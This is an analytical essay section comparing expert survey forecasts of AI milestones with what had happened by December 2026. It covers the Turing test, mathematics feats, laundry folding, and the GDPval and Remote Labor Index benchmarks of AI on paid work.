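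A more basic objection is that the Turing test was never meant to be run. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing's paper presents a thought experiment, and pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky treated it as a definition of the problem and never considered holding practical tests. This may be right about Turing, but it doesn't help a survey designer, who needs an event that people can recognize. Participants in the 2009 AGI conference gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. A machine passed some fifteen years before that date if a five-minute typed game counts. It is still unknown whether a machine can do as well as the man imitating a woman in Turing's game, because the experimenters whose machines passed didn't run that comparison.

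Machines have passed typed Turing tests, but HLMI has not arrived by either definition. This fits Müller and Bostrom's view that HLMI implies passing the Turing test, but passing the test does not imply HLMI.

### Feats from the surveys' own lists

AI Impacts and its collaborators asked about 32 narrow tasks in 2016 and 39 in 2023, most of them described precisely enough to check. The next table compares forecasts for six of these tasks with what has happened. The first five forecast dates are 2016 plus the median number of years given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The last comes from the 2023 survey, which was the first to include that task.

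| Task | Even chance by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2022 | Unclear |
| Write simple algorithms, such as quicksort, in readable Python | 2024 | Met early, on most readings |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met early |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met by 2025 |
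| Routinely think up and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Disputed |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without further human input | After 2047 | Met in 2026, on most readings |

The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics. In November 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best human entrant had scored 90. That was 25 years ahead of the 2016 forecast. Respondents in 2023 expected it within ten years, which was probably still too cautious.

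The last task, for which Grace and colleagues gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples, is the most revealing. In their chart of the 2023 forecasts, it comes just after HLMI, which was given an even chance of arriving by 2047. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI. The next month an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, another famous problem, and a computer checked the main result. One could still ask how much people helped, since the survey question allows no human input after the problem is set.

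Researchers could expect this feat after HLMI without contradicting themselves, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need years for a problem that had defeated them all. But the forecasts suggest that researchers thought only a very general intelligence could produce such a proof, much as Newell and his colleagues had once thought about chess. That inference is reasonable for people, because anyone able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also learn to do a tax return or put up a shelf. A machine that can prove it may not be able to learn those other tasks.

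The forecasts for physical work, by contrast, were too early. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry within six years but to succeed in the Putnam competition only after 34. They could have taken a warning from Michie's remark that everyone is a grandmaster at handling objects. Physical Intelligence's robots were folding clothes in demonstrations by late 2024, but the milestone requires the speed and quality of a store employee, which a video doesn't establish.

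Even these precise descriptions leave room for argument. In the Python task, the system is supposed to have only a specification and some examples of lists being sorted. A language model has also been trained on thousands of sorting programs, so a strict reader could say that it has never done the task as described. The essay has to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 looked for copied text. Many teachers now also use software meant to detect AI writing, and an essay could pass the plagiarism check but fail this one. Other people posed both of the famous math problems, while the survey's theorem task requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself, and to do so routinely. Solving even the best-known problems in mathematics would not by itself meet that requirement.

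The survey defines "feasible" by what a leading laboratory could build, so a successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one shows very little. Perhaps a laboratory could have built a fast laundry robot in 2022 but preferred to work on something else. A demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date at which a milestone became feasible.

Later rounds of the survey don't settle the matter either. Grace and colleagues kept the old tasks on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do them, and the curves they fitted to the answers start at the date of the survey. A respondent who believed that AI could already write a quicksort program could give a very short wait, but the combined forecast would still put the event in the future. So although 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 forecasts had moved to later dates, this doesn't necessarily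 mean that AI had fallen behind expectations.

### Testing AI on paid work

OpenAI built a test called GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well AI does real work before employers adopt it widely. The test covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. These are the occupations in each sector with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and requires a product such as a report or a set of slides. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

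For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They may still have recognized some of the AI work, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best system in the October 2025 paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. Two months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2, and models have improved a good deal since.

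A score of 50% would not mean that the machine equals the expert, because ties count in the machine's favor. Suppose graders call a share $t$ of the comparisons ties and otherwise prefer each side equally often. The machine's score is then

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2},$$

so if a tenth of the comparisons are ties, the machine has to score 55% to be level.

GDPval also leaves out much of each occupation. An occupation qualifies if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, so up to 40% of the job may be non-digital work, which the test omits. GDPval also excludes manual work, communication between people, and tasks that depend on a company's own software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Each request includes all the necessary context, whereas in most jobs finding out what needs doing is part of the work. The models did worse when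 Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

The estimates of time and money saved don't show that the model meets the cost clause of the 2016 definitions. In the main scenario, an expert asks the model for a result, checks it, tries again if necessary, and does the task without the model if no result is satisfactory. This may well be cheaper than an expert working alone, but the machine is not "unaided", as the definitions require.

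The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

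Two tests of AI on paid work, both from October 2025, gave results that differed by a factor of 19, with 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects. Neither figure is current. GDPval consists mostly of office work with full instructions, while the freelance projects were larger, and many required drawings, models or video that had to fit together. The pass marks also differed. Neither result was an estimate of the share of paid work AI could do in 2025, because neither set of tasks was a random sample of all work.

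Freelance projects are still easier to test than jobs. A project has a brief and an end, whereas an employee has to notice problems nobody mentioned, deal with colleagues and remember in June what a customer said in March. Small failures also add up. If a machine does each of 20 connected tasks acceptably 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it gets through all 20 only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

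of the time, unless it or somebody else catches the mistakes. People make mistakes as well, but a competent worker catches many of them. A test of separate tasks doesn't measure this ability very well.

Whether an AI system could pass Nilsson's employment test therefore remains unknown. His sample of 22 jobs included dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, which don't qualify for GDPval and can't be done by a remote freelancer. A machine with perfect scores on both tests might be able to do a large share of office work, but its scores wouldn't show whether it could do those three jobs.

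### The same systems under different criteria

Together, these results give very different answers to the question of whether human-level AI exists.

| Criterion | State in December 2026 | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, typed, 5 or 15 minutes | Met | Whether this is the test that Turing meant |
| Turing test, spoken | Failed by all nine systems that Li and colleagues tested | Whether newer systems would pass, and whether voice should count |
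| Solving a famous open problem | Met | How much people helped |
| Folding laundry like a store employee | Unclear | Speed and quality |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not shown | Whether test tasks can stand for jobs |
| The 2012 definition | Not shown | Whether "most professions" includes manual ones |
| The 2016 definitions | Not met | Very little, since one task or job beyond machines is enough |

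The 2012 definition is the most likely to cause arguments in the next few years. People who count only desk work could soon claim that machines meet it, while those who include nurses and electricians could deny it for much longer. The 2016 definitions are much less open to this kind of dispute, but only because they are so hard to meet.

### Thresholds on all work as warnings

Conversation and specific feats have turned out to be poor guides to general ability, which might be a reason to define human-level AI by the ability to do all human work. But that threshold could be met too late to serve as a warning. If the median forecasts that Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected were right, AI would be able to do half of paid tasks 40 years before it could do 99% of them.

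An AI system can be dangerous even if it couldn't hold down a job. For example, a program that strangers mistake for a person can be used for fraud. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the imitation game could act as a "red flag" for chatbots capable of taking advantage of people. The Turing test could serve this purpose even though it is a poor measure of intelligence.

Patwardhan and colleagues measure AI abilities directly because adoption and growth figures show the effects of AI only after they have happened. A threshold that covers every occupation also measures ability, but anyone relying on it could be warned just as late.

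Treating a feat as a warning can raise a false alarm. I. J. Good expected a chess program of grandmaster strength to bring "ultra-intelligence" very near, and anyone who acted on that in 1997 would have been decades too early. The risk is smaller if the feat is dangerous or important in itself. An AI that can find security flaws, for example, is useful to attackers even if it fails at simple physical tasks. The 2023 survey includes several tasks of this kind, such as finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, improving a language model without help, and carrying out a publishable study in machine learning.

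Respondents in 2023 expected all three of these milestones before HLMI, and the first two within ten years. That would leave some time to react if milestones arrive in roughly the order people expect. But AI has already solved the open problem in mathematics, which respondents expected to happen after HLMI.
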